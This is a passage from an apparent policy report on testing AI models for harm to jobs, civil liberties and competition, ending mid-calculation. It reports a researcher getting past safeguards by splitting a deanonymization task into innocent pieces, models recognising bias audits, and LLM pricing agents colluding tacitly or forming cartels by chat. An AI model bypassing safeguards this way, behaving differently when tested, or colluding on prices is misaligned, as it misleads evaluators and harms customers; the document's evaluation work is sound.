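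1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than others, so layoff statistics would not have shown the change. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and other occupations, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

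The labels for automation and complementary use give some support to AI as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included automation, complementary use and total use of Claude in one statistical model, only automation was associated with a clear fall in young people's employment. Employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. For workers over 40, complementary use was associated with slightly higher employment. One possible reason is that AI can reproduce the knowledge new graduates have from textbooks and written procedures more easily than skills that people learn on the job.

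### Rival explanations

Other things changed at about the same time as ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and many people had started working from home, where it is harder to train a beginner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations with a slightly different comparison, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms they could follow from 2018. The table shows how much of the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 remains after they adjust for each factor:

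| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Working from home | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office work.

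Over-hiring at technology companies can't account for most of the gap either, because the results barely change when the study leaves out computer occupations and shrink only slightly when it leaves out technology firms. If all exposed occupations had simply grown too fast during the pandemic, the correction should have ended by November 2022. By then, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed had returned to its 2018–2019 level, after rising by about 13 points by mid-2020. It has since fallen to about 17 points below that level, and it kept falling while interest rates were falling.

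Studies differ on how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work explained much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll records and found that AI exposure still mattered after accounting for remote work.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. This may be because something other than AI reduced demand for graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may affect graduates most because it is good at the kind of knowledge that degrees provide, so adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right, so a range of 9 to 18 points is a better summary than either figure alone.

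A more serious doubt is whether the firms in the ADP payroll data represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for the youngest workers was −13.2 points in the payroll data but only −2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey (95% confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1). The payroll data include few very small firms and too many workers in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary of their study, reports that the difference between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Part of the difference reflects recent revisions to the survey's population weights.

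AI has probably contributed to weaker hiring of young people in some occupations, since interest rates and over-hiring don't explain why the gap between occupations follows automation so closely. But 19% is the size of that gap, and it would be wrong to report it as the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed.

### What Danish registers show

Exposure studies compare occupations without knowing which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could compare employers directly, because Statistics Denmark linked answers to their survey with government records of each respondent's pay and hours. They used a method called *difference-in-differences*. If pay rises by 5% after ChatGPT's release for both chatbot users and similar non-users, the estimated effect is zero, even though both groups are better off.

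The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024. This held even for people who used chatbots daily. But users' work had changed. Most spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have moved to a different occupation, and earnings grew about 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed workers.

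Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark as it did in the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut or slow their hiring of young people more than other workplaces. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation of the American results, that firms buy AI and then stop recruiting juniors.

The Danish comparison of adopters and non-adopters doesn't rule out an effect of AI. If employers throughout an industry postpone hiring because they expect AI to improve, adopters and non-adopters will look alike. The comparison can also be misleading when adopters take business from their rivals, as in the example with the 18% price cut. The Danish results end in December 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text. Since then, the American gap has widened, and the newest agents can carry out much longer tasks.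 The Danish result is therefore weak evidence about 2026.

### What governments collect

Danish employers report every employee's earnings, hours and occupation each month, and the records go back to 2008. Statistics Denmark can also survey any group of workers through the digital mailbox that every resident has. The United States has no equivalent records. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, its main employment and business surveys either do not collect the necessary details or are too small to give precise results for groups such as young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

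American proposals focus on employers' own accounts of why jobs disappear. In November 2025 Senator Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, and to report AI-related hiring, retraining and posts they had decided not to fill. New York State has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to the mass layoffs they report.

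Unfilled posts are the most useful item in the Hawley-Warner bill, because the American gap comes from hiring. Mass-layoff notices don't cover a firm that stops recruiting graduates. But any such report depends on what an employer is willing to say. One company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway in order to seem modern to investors, while another might avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Many managers also won't know whether they would have filled a post without AI.

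The White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Workforce Research Hub under the Department of Labor, and Britain announced an AI and Future of Work Unit in January 2026. Such an office could learn more about AI's effect on jobs and pay from linked data than by asking employers to estimate it. It could ask a sample of firms each year which AI products they use and for which tasks, then follow their hiring, pay and staff numbers in tax records. The survey would have to start before most firms adopt AI agents, or there would be no baseline.

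### Whether to test models for job loss

The best argument for testing AI models for their effects on jobs is that it gives governments time to prepare. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that adoption rates and growth figures lag behind a technology, while a capability test can reveal what is possible before firms use it widely. Governments need that time because a training scheme or a reform of unemployment insurance can take years to set up. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. They contrast this with economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. If Amodei is even half right, a government that waits for payroll data will act too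 late for many of the people affected.

Opponents can reply that job loss, unlike a cyberattack, can come with benefits for other people. The ability that lets a model replace an insurance clerk also makes insurance cheaper, and a regulator that blocked models with high GDPval scores would be blocking the most useful ones. Holding back a single model would also save few jobs if employers could buy a similar one from another developer. Unemployment benefits, retraining and taxes can help people who lose their jobs without a labour ministry having to prove that a particular model was responsible.

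These arguments are convincing against a release threshold for job loss, since the elasticity example shows that the same score can precede a fall or a rise in employment. They are much weaker against testing itself. A government could test models twice a year on work from occupations that employ many people, with human graders, and use the results to decide where to survey employers and where to prepare support. For call-centre staff, it would need a new test with live conversations, which neither GDPval nor the RLI includes.

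Developers could provide data on how customers use their models, which no statistics office can collect. Anthropic already publishes this data by task. If a law required every large developer to report it in a common format, with safeguards for users' privacy, officials could see where people had started to hand over whole tasks to AI. Lund and colleagues want policymakers to prepare for changes instead of trying to predict them, and would also involve workers in producing the evidence. Workers are often the first to know that an employer has stopped replacing people who leave.

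## Testing for harm to civil liberties

Clause (D) of S. 2938 also covers civil liberties, which the bill does not define. No single test could cover them all, but an evaluator can test four of them separately: equal treatment, privacy (including freedom from surveillance), free expression, and due process, meaning a fair procedure for anyone an authority makes a decision about. These can conflict. A police camera system that made equally few mistakes with every ethnic group would do well on equal treatment, but its accuracy would also make it a better tool for tracking everyone in a city.

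### Paired-profile audits of hiring and lending

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending fictitious job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In an American study, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies. Applicants with distinctively white names got a call back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

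Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of test on 14 language models. They matched pairs of fictitious candidates to 6,006 real job advertisements. The models saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to whether that person should get a phone interview. Only pairs that got different answers reveal an effect of the name:

gap = (pairs where only the white name got a yes − pairs where only the Black name did) ÷ all pairs

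GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers to the two names in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 of them and the other name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. If the name had made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would have split about evenly, and chance would rarely have produced a split more uneven than 735 to 661.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. A three-point advantage for Black applicants is also unequal treatment. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation. But it is a good reason not to rely on an old audit, because the direction of the bias can reverse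 when a supplier switches to a new model.

An audit's result can depend on how the auditor asks the question. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. For lending, they used 12 consumer credit files, each under 40 names. The models had to rate an application from 1 to 5, approve or reject it, or rank four applications side by side. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

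This evidence is stronger for hiring than for lending. In hiring, extra data ruled out an average ranking penalty for Black candidates of more than about 0.05 places. The lending test could have missed a penalty of up to about 0.13 places, roughly twice the largest reported in an earlier study of charity applications. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their method by planting artificial bias in some results, and it reliably found the large effects but not the smallest ones.

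Models can often tell that they are being audited. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models said it was a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. That fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality, which disguised the comparison. The models may not have tied the identical applications because they recognized a test, since they also tied applications that differed only in the candidate's hobby. Either way, the ties don't show how a model would rank real applicants.

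Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race that the study measured. An auditor who always lists the white applicant first could therefore mistake the effect of list order for racial bias. In a sound audit, the auditor shuffles the order, disguises the comparison, and uses the same format as the employer or bank, since a result for ratings may not hold for rankings.

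Even a perfect paired audit misses bias in the criteria themselves. If a bank's model marks down people who have moved house often, it will treat both members of every pair alike and still reject more applicants from groups that move more. To find this, evaluators need the outcomes of real applicants:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

Under a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6. That doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debts, but it helps the evaluator decide what to investigate. A disparity can affect many people even when the ratio is above 0.8. With approval rates of 56% and 54%, the ratio is 0.96, but if half a million people from the second group apply,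 10,000 fewer are approved than would be at the first group's rate.

Outsiders can run a paired audit on any model they can access, but only the employer, the lender or their supplier has data on the real outcomes. Lawsuits may reveal some of this data. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to most of the largest American companies, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

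### Face recognition errors by group

Face recognition software scores how alike two photographs are and reports a match when the score passes a threshold that the user sets. It can wrongly match photographs of two different people, which is a *false positive*, or fail to match two photographs of the same person. When NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019, false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rates tended to be highest for East Asian and African faces. Some algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters.

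Britain has newer results for software that its police use. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, describes a test of the algorithm behind the Police National Database, which officers use to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with custody photos. Testers photographed 401 people, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. Some searches were for people in the collection, and 3,914 were for people who were not, so any match was false.

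| Ethnic group | False positives at a threshold of 0.8 | Correct matches at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The exact ratio between the groups is unreliable, because a rate of 0.04% can come from only one or two false matches. But the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The average for Black people also hides a difference between men (0.4%) and women (9.9%), which an evaluator would have missed by breaking results down by race and by sex but not by both together.

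Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive, but the software then missed 13% of Black people and only 2% of Asian people. A miss leaves a suspect unidentified, while a false positive puts suspicion on someone who merely has a photo in the database. False positives are usually worse for the person concerned, which favours the higher threshold.

The absence of false positives in 3,914 searches at 0.9 is less reassuring for the real database, which holds more than 19 million photos, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 0.08%. False positives rise roughly in proportion to the number of photos, so with 100 times as many photos the rate could be around 8%. The uncertainty is even greater because the searches involved only 401 people.

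### What a low error rate means on the street

*Live* face recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. In a 2023 test of software for London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), the system recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist and raised a false alert for 1 passer-by in 6,000, as Security Matters reported. Those rates sound excellent. But if 100,000 people pass the camera and ten of them are wanted:

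false alerts = 100,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 17

correct alerts = 10 × 0.89 ≈ 9

share of alerts that are wrong = 17 ÷ (17 + 9) ≈ 65%

About two alerts in three would point to the wrong person, because almost everyone in the crowd is not wanted. The *precision*, which is the share of alerts that are correct, is 35% here. The *recall*, which is the share of wanted people the system finds, is 89%. A supplier can truthfully advertise the recall without mentioning the precision.

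Precision depends heavily on the watchlist. The 1 in 6,000 rate was for a list of 10,000 faces, and Computer Weekly gives 1 in 60,000 for a list of 1,000. With the shorter list, the same crowd would produce about two false alerts. If all ten wanted people were still on the list, about one alert in six would be wrong.

Police records show a much lower rate of false alerts than the test. The Met counted ten in the year to September 2025, when its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces, and none led to an arrest (BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*). At the test's rate of 1 in 6,000, there would have been about 500. The deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), so the great majority of alerts must have been correct. A stricter threshold for matches could explain much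 of the difference.

Other forces' results vary with the number of wanted people who happen to pass. Cameras at London railway stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false (Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026)). The false alert rate was tiny even though the precision was zero. Essex Police scanned a similar number and got 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no reported false positives (ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026)). None of these records includes the number of wanted people who walked past unnoticed. Measuring that requires a test like the laboratory's, in which known volunteers walk through the crowd.

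Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but the second claim depends on who was scanned. If 40% of the people scanned were Black and everyone was equally likely to trigger a false alert, there would be only about a 1.2% chance of eight or more of the ten involving Black people. For the imbalance not to be significant at the usual 5% level, about half or more of the people scanned would have to be Black, which is possible in some neighbourhoods. The alerts also may not have been independent, since one poor watchlist photo can cause several. The Met could settle whether the imbalance is significant by publishing the make-up of the crowds and the watchlists. A court has since found the force's use of the technology lawful, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review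 over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

Small numbers also weaken a finding in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory found the system equitable at a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, but only three test subjects triggered a false alert at that setting, even with a watchlist of 180,000. That is too few to compare six groups. At a threshold of 50, which produced more false alerts, the differences between groups became significant and the system failed. Buyers should therefore ask how many errors underlie any finding of fairness, and ask for results at a looser setting than the one they plan to use.

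### Identifying anonymous people

Language models now threaten anonymity online, as face recognition does in the street. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with web access a summary of what a person had written under a pseudonym and asked it to identify the person. They mostly used people who had linked their account on the forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn page, so that they could check the agent's answers without exposing anyone. They removed the links and other direct identifiers first.

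| People to identify | Correctly identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit users, two smaller groups | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| 33 scientists in published interviews | 27% (9 people) | 82% |

The test on the scientists is the most realistic, because they had spoken to Anthropic for a study and the company had removed identifying details before releasing the transcripts. Its results are also the least certain, because the researchers had to judge for themselves whether each identification was correct.

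The Hacker News figure probably overstates the risk to a careful person. Someone who links an account to a professional profile was not trying to hide, and may have left more clues. Lermen and colleagues expect their rate of false identifications to carry over to real cases better than their success rate. But they mostly searched for people they knew could be found. If many of the targets had no public profile, a larger share of the agent's answers would be wrong, just as most alerts are false on a street with few wanted people.

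The more important result is that each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or $1.50 to $6 for every Hacker News user correctly identified, for work that might take a human investigator hours. A skilled investigator could already do this to one whistleblower, but a model could let an employer or a government try it on every critic it has. As with automated cyberattacks, the danger comes from the number of attempts, so cost per correct identification is a better indicator of it than skill.

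There is little published evidence on whether models refuse to help with unlawful monitoring. In the test on scientists, the agent named nobody in 22 of 33 cases, but the researchers counted refusals together with cases where it found no good match. An earlier researcher had got past the safeguards by breaking the task into innocent-looking pieces, which Lermen and colleagues did not need to do.

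A dedicated test could give a model the same tracking task with different explanations: a charity is looking for a missing person, a company wants to know which staff are organising a union, or a police officer has a warrant. Testers would record how often the model helps in each case, and how often a false explanation gets it to help. However, the model cannot check whether the warrant exists, or know whether a government agency that asks it to combine a million location records is acting within the law.

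### The dispute over domestic surveillance

In 2026 that question led to an open conflict between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic allowed military use of its Claude models with two exceptions, mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. It enforced these exceptions through its contract and safeguards built into the models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The department wanted both exceptions removed so that it could use the models for any lawful purpose.

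The two positions differ because much surveillance is lawful. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a model can assemble them into a picture of someone's whole life. A contract that permits all lawful uses also permits this kind of surveillance.

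OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the first version restricted monitoring of "private information" but did not prevent the use of data bought from brokers. An amendment of 2 March explicitly covers purchased data and prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement (OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026)). The amendment changed what the department was allowed to do but did not change the model, so no test of the model could have detected the difference.

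The amended wording still leaves gaps. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asks how a ban on "deliberate" surveillance applies to Americans whose details turn up incidentally in a large dataset. OpenAI answers such worries partly by pointing out that it runs the models on its own cloud with its own safeguards and involves staff with security clearance, so it expects to notice a breach. These measures offer more protection than a promise alone, but outsiders can't verify them.

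In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk under two laws. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, with the majority citing the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. As of 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

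The majority's reasoning matters for test design. A refusal that a civil liberties evaluator would record as a success is a defect to the Pentagon. Someone has to decide which it is before the test begins, and the evaluator has no authority to do so. The evaluator can, however, read the contract alongside the results and establish which safeguards are active in the version the agency uses, who sees the logs, and what happens if the supplier objects.

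### Censorship and political slant

A language model can restrict free expression by withholding information for political reasons, or by helping one side of an argument more than the other. To test for censorship, evaluators ask about politically sensitive events and compare the answers with documented facts and with other models' answers. They should ask in several languages, because a model may answer freely in English but evade the same question in Chinese. They should also test the downloadable model and the app separately, since a company can add a filter to the app that isn't in the model.

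In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre found that they repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models tested for comparison. This is useful evidence for a ministry that wants a chatbot to answer questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, but it does not measure political neutrality in general. The test covered only one government's narratives, an agency of a rival government chose them, and the White House's AI Action Plan had asked for such evaluations of Chinese models. It would take another test to show whether American models repeat the US government's preferred account of events. A model that did well on CAISI's test could also breach China's content rules.

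Tests for slant on domestic politics often work like paired-profile audits. In November 2025 Anthropic published one with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model scored well if it put equal effort into both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic built the test and used a Claude model to grade the answers, so the small differences at the top mean little. All four models are now out of date.

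Another approach is to ask the public whether models' answers seem politically slanted. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. This approach measures perceived slant, which matters for trust. But an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who has the facts wrong, and vague answers could improve a model's score.

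These tests define neutrality in different ways: as equal effort for both sides, equal approval from both sides, or fidelity to the evidence even when it favors one side. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral and that developers should aim for approximations suited to each situation. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" illustrates the difficulty. It requires the models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, but it also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Evaluators can partly avoid taking sides by reporting refusals, factual errors and unequal effort separately instead of combining them into one bias score. Measuring whether slanted answers change people's minds requires persuasion experiments.

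### Due process and impact assessments

Due process depends on the procedures around the model. Someone who loses a welfare benefit because of a wrong prediction needs to learn that software was involved, get a reason, and reach a person with the power to correct the mistake. Evaluators can test each of these, for example by filing trial appeals and timing the response, or by planting wrong recommendations among genuine ones and counting how many the staff catch.

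Governments often cite human review as a safeguard without testing it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on a new British police algorithm stresses that trained operators, not the software, will decide whether a face matches. The National Physical Laboratory tested the existing algorithm without operators, so its results don't show how many of the false matches they would have caught.

Several governments instead require an *impact assessment* before a system is used. This is a structured review of whom the system could harm and how. The European, Canadian and American versions differ most in the consequences of the result.

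| | EU: fundamental rights impact assessment | Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | US: rules for high-impact federal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | Federal agencies, outside national security systems |
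| Form | Written account of the use, the people affected, the risks, human oversight and complaints | Scored questionnaire that gives a level from I to IV | Written account of purpose, data, impacts and costs, with an independent review |
| What follows | The user notifies a regulator; there is no pass mark | The level determines which safeguards apply | An official accepts the risk in writing; agencies must stop uses that break the rules, unless they grant a waiver |
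| Start | December 2027, for most high-risk uses | 2020 | April 2026 |

The Canadian version is the easiest to follow step by step because it produces a number. For example, an immigration department might want software that sorts visa applications into simple and complex ones and approves the simple ones automatically.

1. While designing the system, officials answer questions about its risks, such as how far a decision affects someone's rights and how easily the department could reverse it. The answers add up to a raw impact score, say 58% of the maximum.
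2. They answer a second set of questions about precautions, such as consultation, data quality and procedures for appeal. Say that they get 82% of the available points.
3. If the precautions earn at least 80%, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score, which gives 58 × 0.85 = 49.3%.
4. A score of 26–50% is level II and 51–75% is level III, so the system drops from level III to level II.
5. The department applies the safeguards for that level, publishes the assessment, and updates it when the system changes.

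The deduction has a large effect in this example because a person must make the final decision at level III, while the software may decide alone at level II. If the department had scored 79% for its precautions, it would have had to leave the final decision to a person. The department also answers the questions itself, so officials who want automatic approval have a reason to score their own system generously. A reviewer should start with systems that fall just below a boundary and check the answers that put them there.

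There is limited evidence on whether such reviews change decisions, and some of it is discouraging. Wilding and Boffey reported that British police forces successfully lobbied to use a face recognition system they knew to be biased, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late 2025. It called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)). The test found a serious problem and a setting that would reduce it, but the people who could change the setting also wanted more leads.

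Testing seems to have had more influence on the replacement algorithm. The Home Office considered performance in its own tests when choosing it, and says evidence from the laboratory will inform the settings. Test results are easier to act on before a purchase, when nobody yet depends on the system.

New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring tools but lets them decide for themselves whether their software is covered. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and some may have had results they preferred not to publish. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, so a regulator would learn more if employers also had to declare which tools they use and why they consider them exempt.

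## Testing for harm to economic competition

AI can harm competition in two ways. A few companies may come to control AI, so that everyone who needs it has to accept their prices and terms. AI may also weaken competition in other markets, for instance if two competing petrol stations let software set their prices and the software stops undercutting the other station. The phrase "economic competition" in clause (D) of S. 2938 is broad enough to cover both. Authorities study control over AI mainly through market data, but an evaluator can test for the second harm by running pricing software in a simulated market and recording the prices it sets.

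### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually start with market shares. They often summarise them with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. If four AI developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index runs from almost 0, for a market with thousands of tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The threshold was 2,500 until 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The example market exceeds both thresholds. Under the current guidelines, a merger is presumed illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. A merger of the two smallest developers in the example would meet both conditions, because it would raise the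 index by 400, to 3,400. The second Trump administration has kept these guidelines, The Global Legal Post reports.

Authorities rarely know every firm's share, but they can calculate the index's lowest possible value from several firms' combined share, because the index is lowest when those firms are equal in size. *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market for AI agents. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives figures for two markets that supply AI developers.

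| Market | Known shares | Lowest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors, the main AI chips (2023) | Nvidia, 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing (2023) | Three firms, 74% | 1,825 |
| AI agents (2026) | Three firms, 84% | 2,352 |

All three markets are highly concentrated by the American standard, though cloud computing only just. The result for agents depends on how the authority defines the market. Including search engines, which answer many of the same questions, would change the shares. The result also depends on what the authority counts, since a developer with most of the free users may have few of the paying businesses. A high index doesn't prove harm. The OECD says that whether concentration in chips and cloud computing is a problem depends partly on how the firms behave.

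### Why market shares in AI date quickly

Market shares are least reliable for the models themselves. The OECD found that data on these shares are hard to obtain, and that a developer offering the best performance for a given price usually keeps that position for only a few months. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while the price of using a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80%. A company may still be paying for a model it chose a year ago, even though three rivals have since overtaken it, so the supplier's share is a poor guide to who will win the next contract.

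The think tank cep worried that one company might dominate the market for models. Two years later, cep's *Competition in GenAI* found that this market had become notably more competitive than cep had expected, but that Nvidia's dominance in chips had grown. Old market share figures are therefore probably more reliable for chips than for models.

Evaluators can learn more about models and agents from how easily customers could switch to a competitor. The Autorité de la concurrence found that newcomers can build an agent fairly easily, because they can use someone else's model, but that they have much more trouble reaching users. Microsoft includes Copilot in Office 365, and Google includes Gemini in Android. Agents also keep a history of each user, which makes it harder for users to switch.

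An authority could directly measure how hard it is to switch models. It could ask an insurer to run its usual tasks on a rival's model, then count the hours the insurer's engineers need to restore the original quality. A supplier with 60% of the market may have less power over its customers if they can switch in a week than a supplier with 30% whose customers would need a year. For consumers, the authority could move volunteers to a different assistant and record what they lose.

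Exclusive deals are hard to detect from market shares until it is too late, so authorities have to obtain the contracts. The French authority calls for particular attention to large technology companies' partnerships with competing agent developers and investments in them. Access to a popular service can matter as much as a contract. In January 2026, Meta restricted other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp's interface for businesses. In June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore their access while it investigates, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*.

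Companies that control AI agents could also gain power over the shops those agents recommend. The French authority asked ChatGPT and Gemini 550 shopping questions and recorded which websites they visited and cited. ChatGPT consulted the forum Reddit for 87.4% of the questions about what to buy but cited it in only 1.0% of its answers. Gemini's most frequent source was YouTube, which Google owns. YouTube's popularity alone could explain this, and the authority calls the results illustrative. A better test for favouritism would give the agent two offers that differ only in whether its owner profits from the sale, similar to the paired audits of hiring software.

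### Pricing agents in a simulated market

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. In *tacit collusion*, each seller avoids cutting its price because it expects the others to cut theirs in response. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), so it may not apply to tacit collusion, although customers pay the higher price either way.

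*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI agents would behave like this. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and a separate language model sets each firm's price in each of 300 rounds. Customers tend to choose the cheaper product, and buy nothing if both are too expensive. Each agent sees both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. The agents can't message each other, and the researchers don't tell them how demand works or that the competitor is also a computer.

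Fish and colleagues calculated two prices for comparison. At the competitive price, 1.47, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, 1.92, is what someone who owned both firms would charge.

They also compared two prompts that told the agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The first added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second added that a lower price than the competitor's usually leads to more sales. Near the end of the runs, GPT-4 charged 1.69 on average with the second prompt. It charged more with the first, sometimes more than a monopolist would.

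To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price, so trying to avoid a price war seems to be one cause, though there may be others.

Agents that can talk may collude openly. *Emergent price-fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, reports that models from every major developer formed cartels in a simulated auction with an optional chat channel. One agent wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Investigators can at least search for messages like this.

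### The collusion index

Researchers compare such experiments with a *collusion index*, which measures how much of a monopolist's extra profit the firms manage to capture:

collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

When Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the prompt about profitability, each firm earned 27.19 a round on average. The competitive profit was 22.29 and the monopoly profit 33.75:

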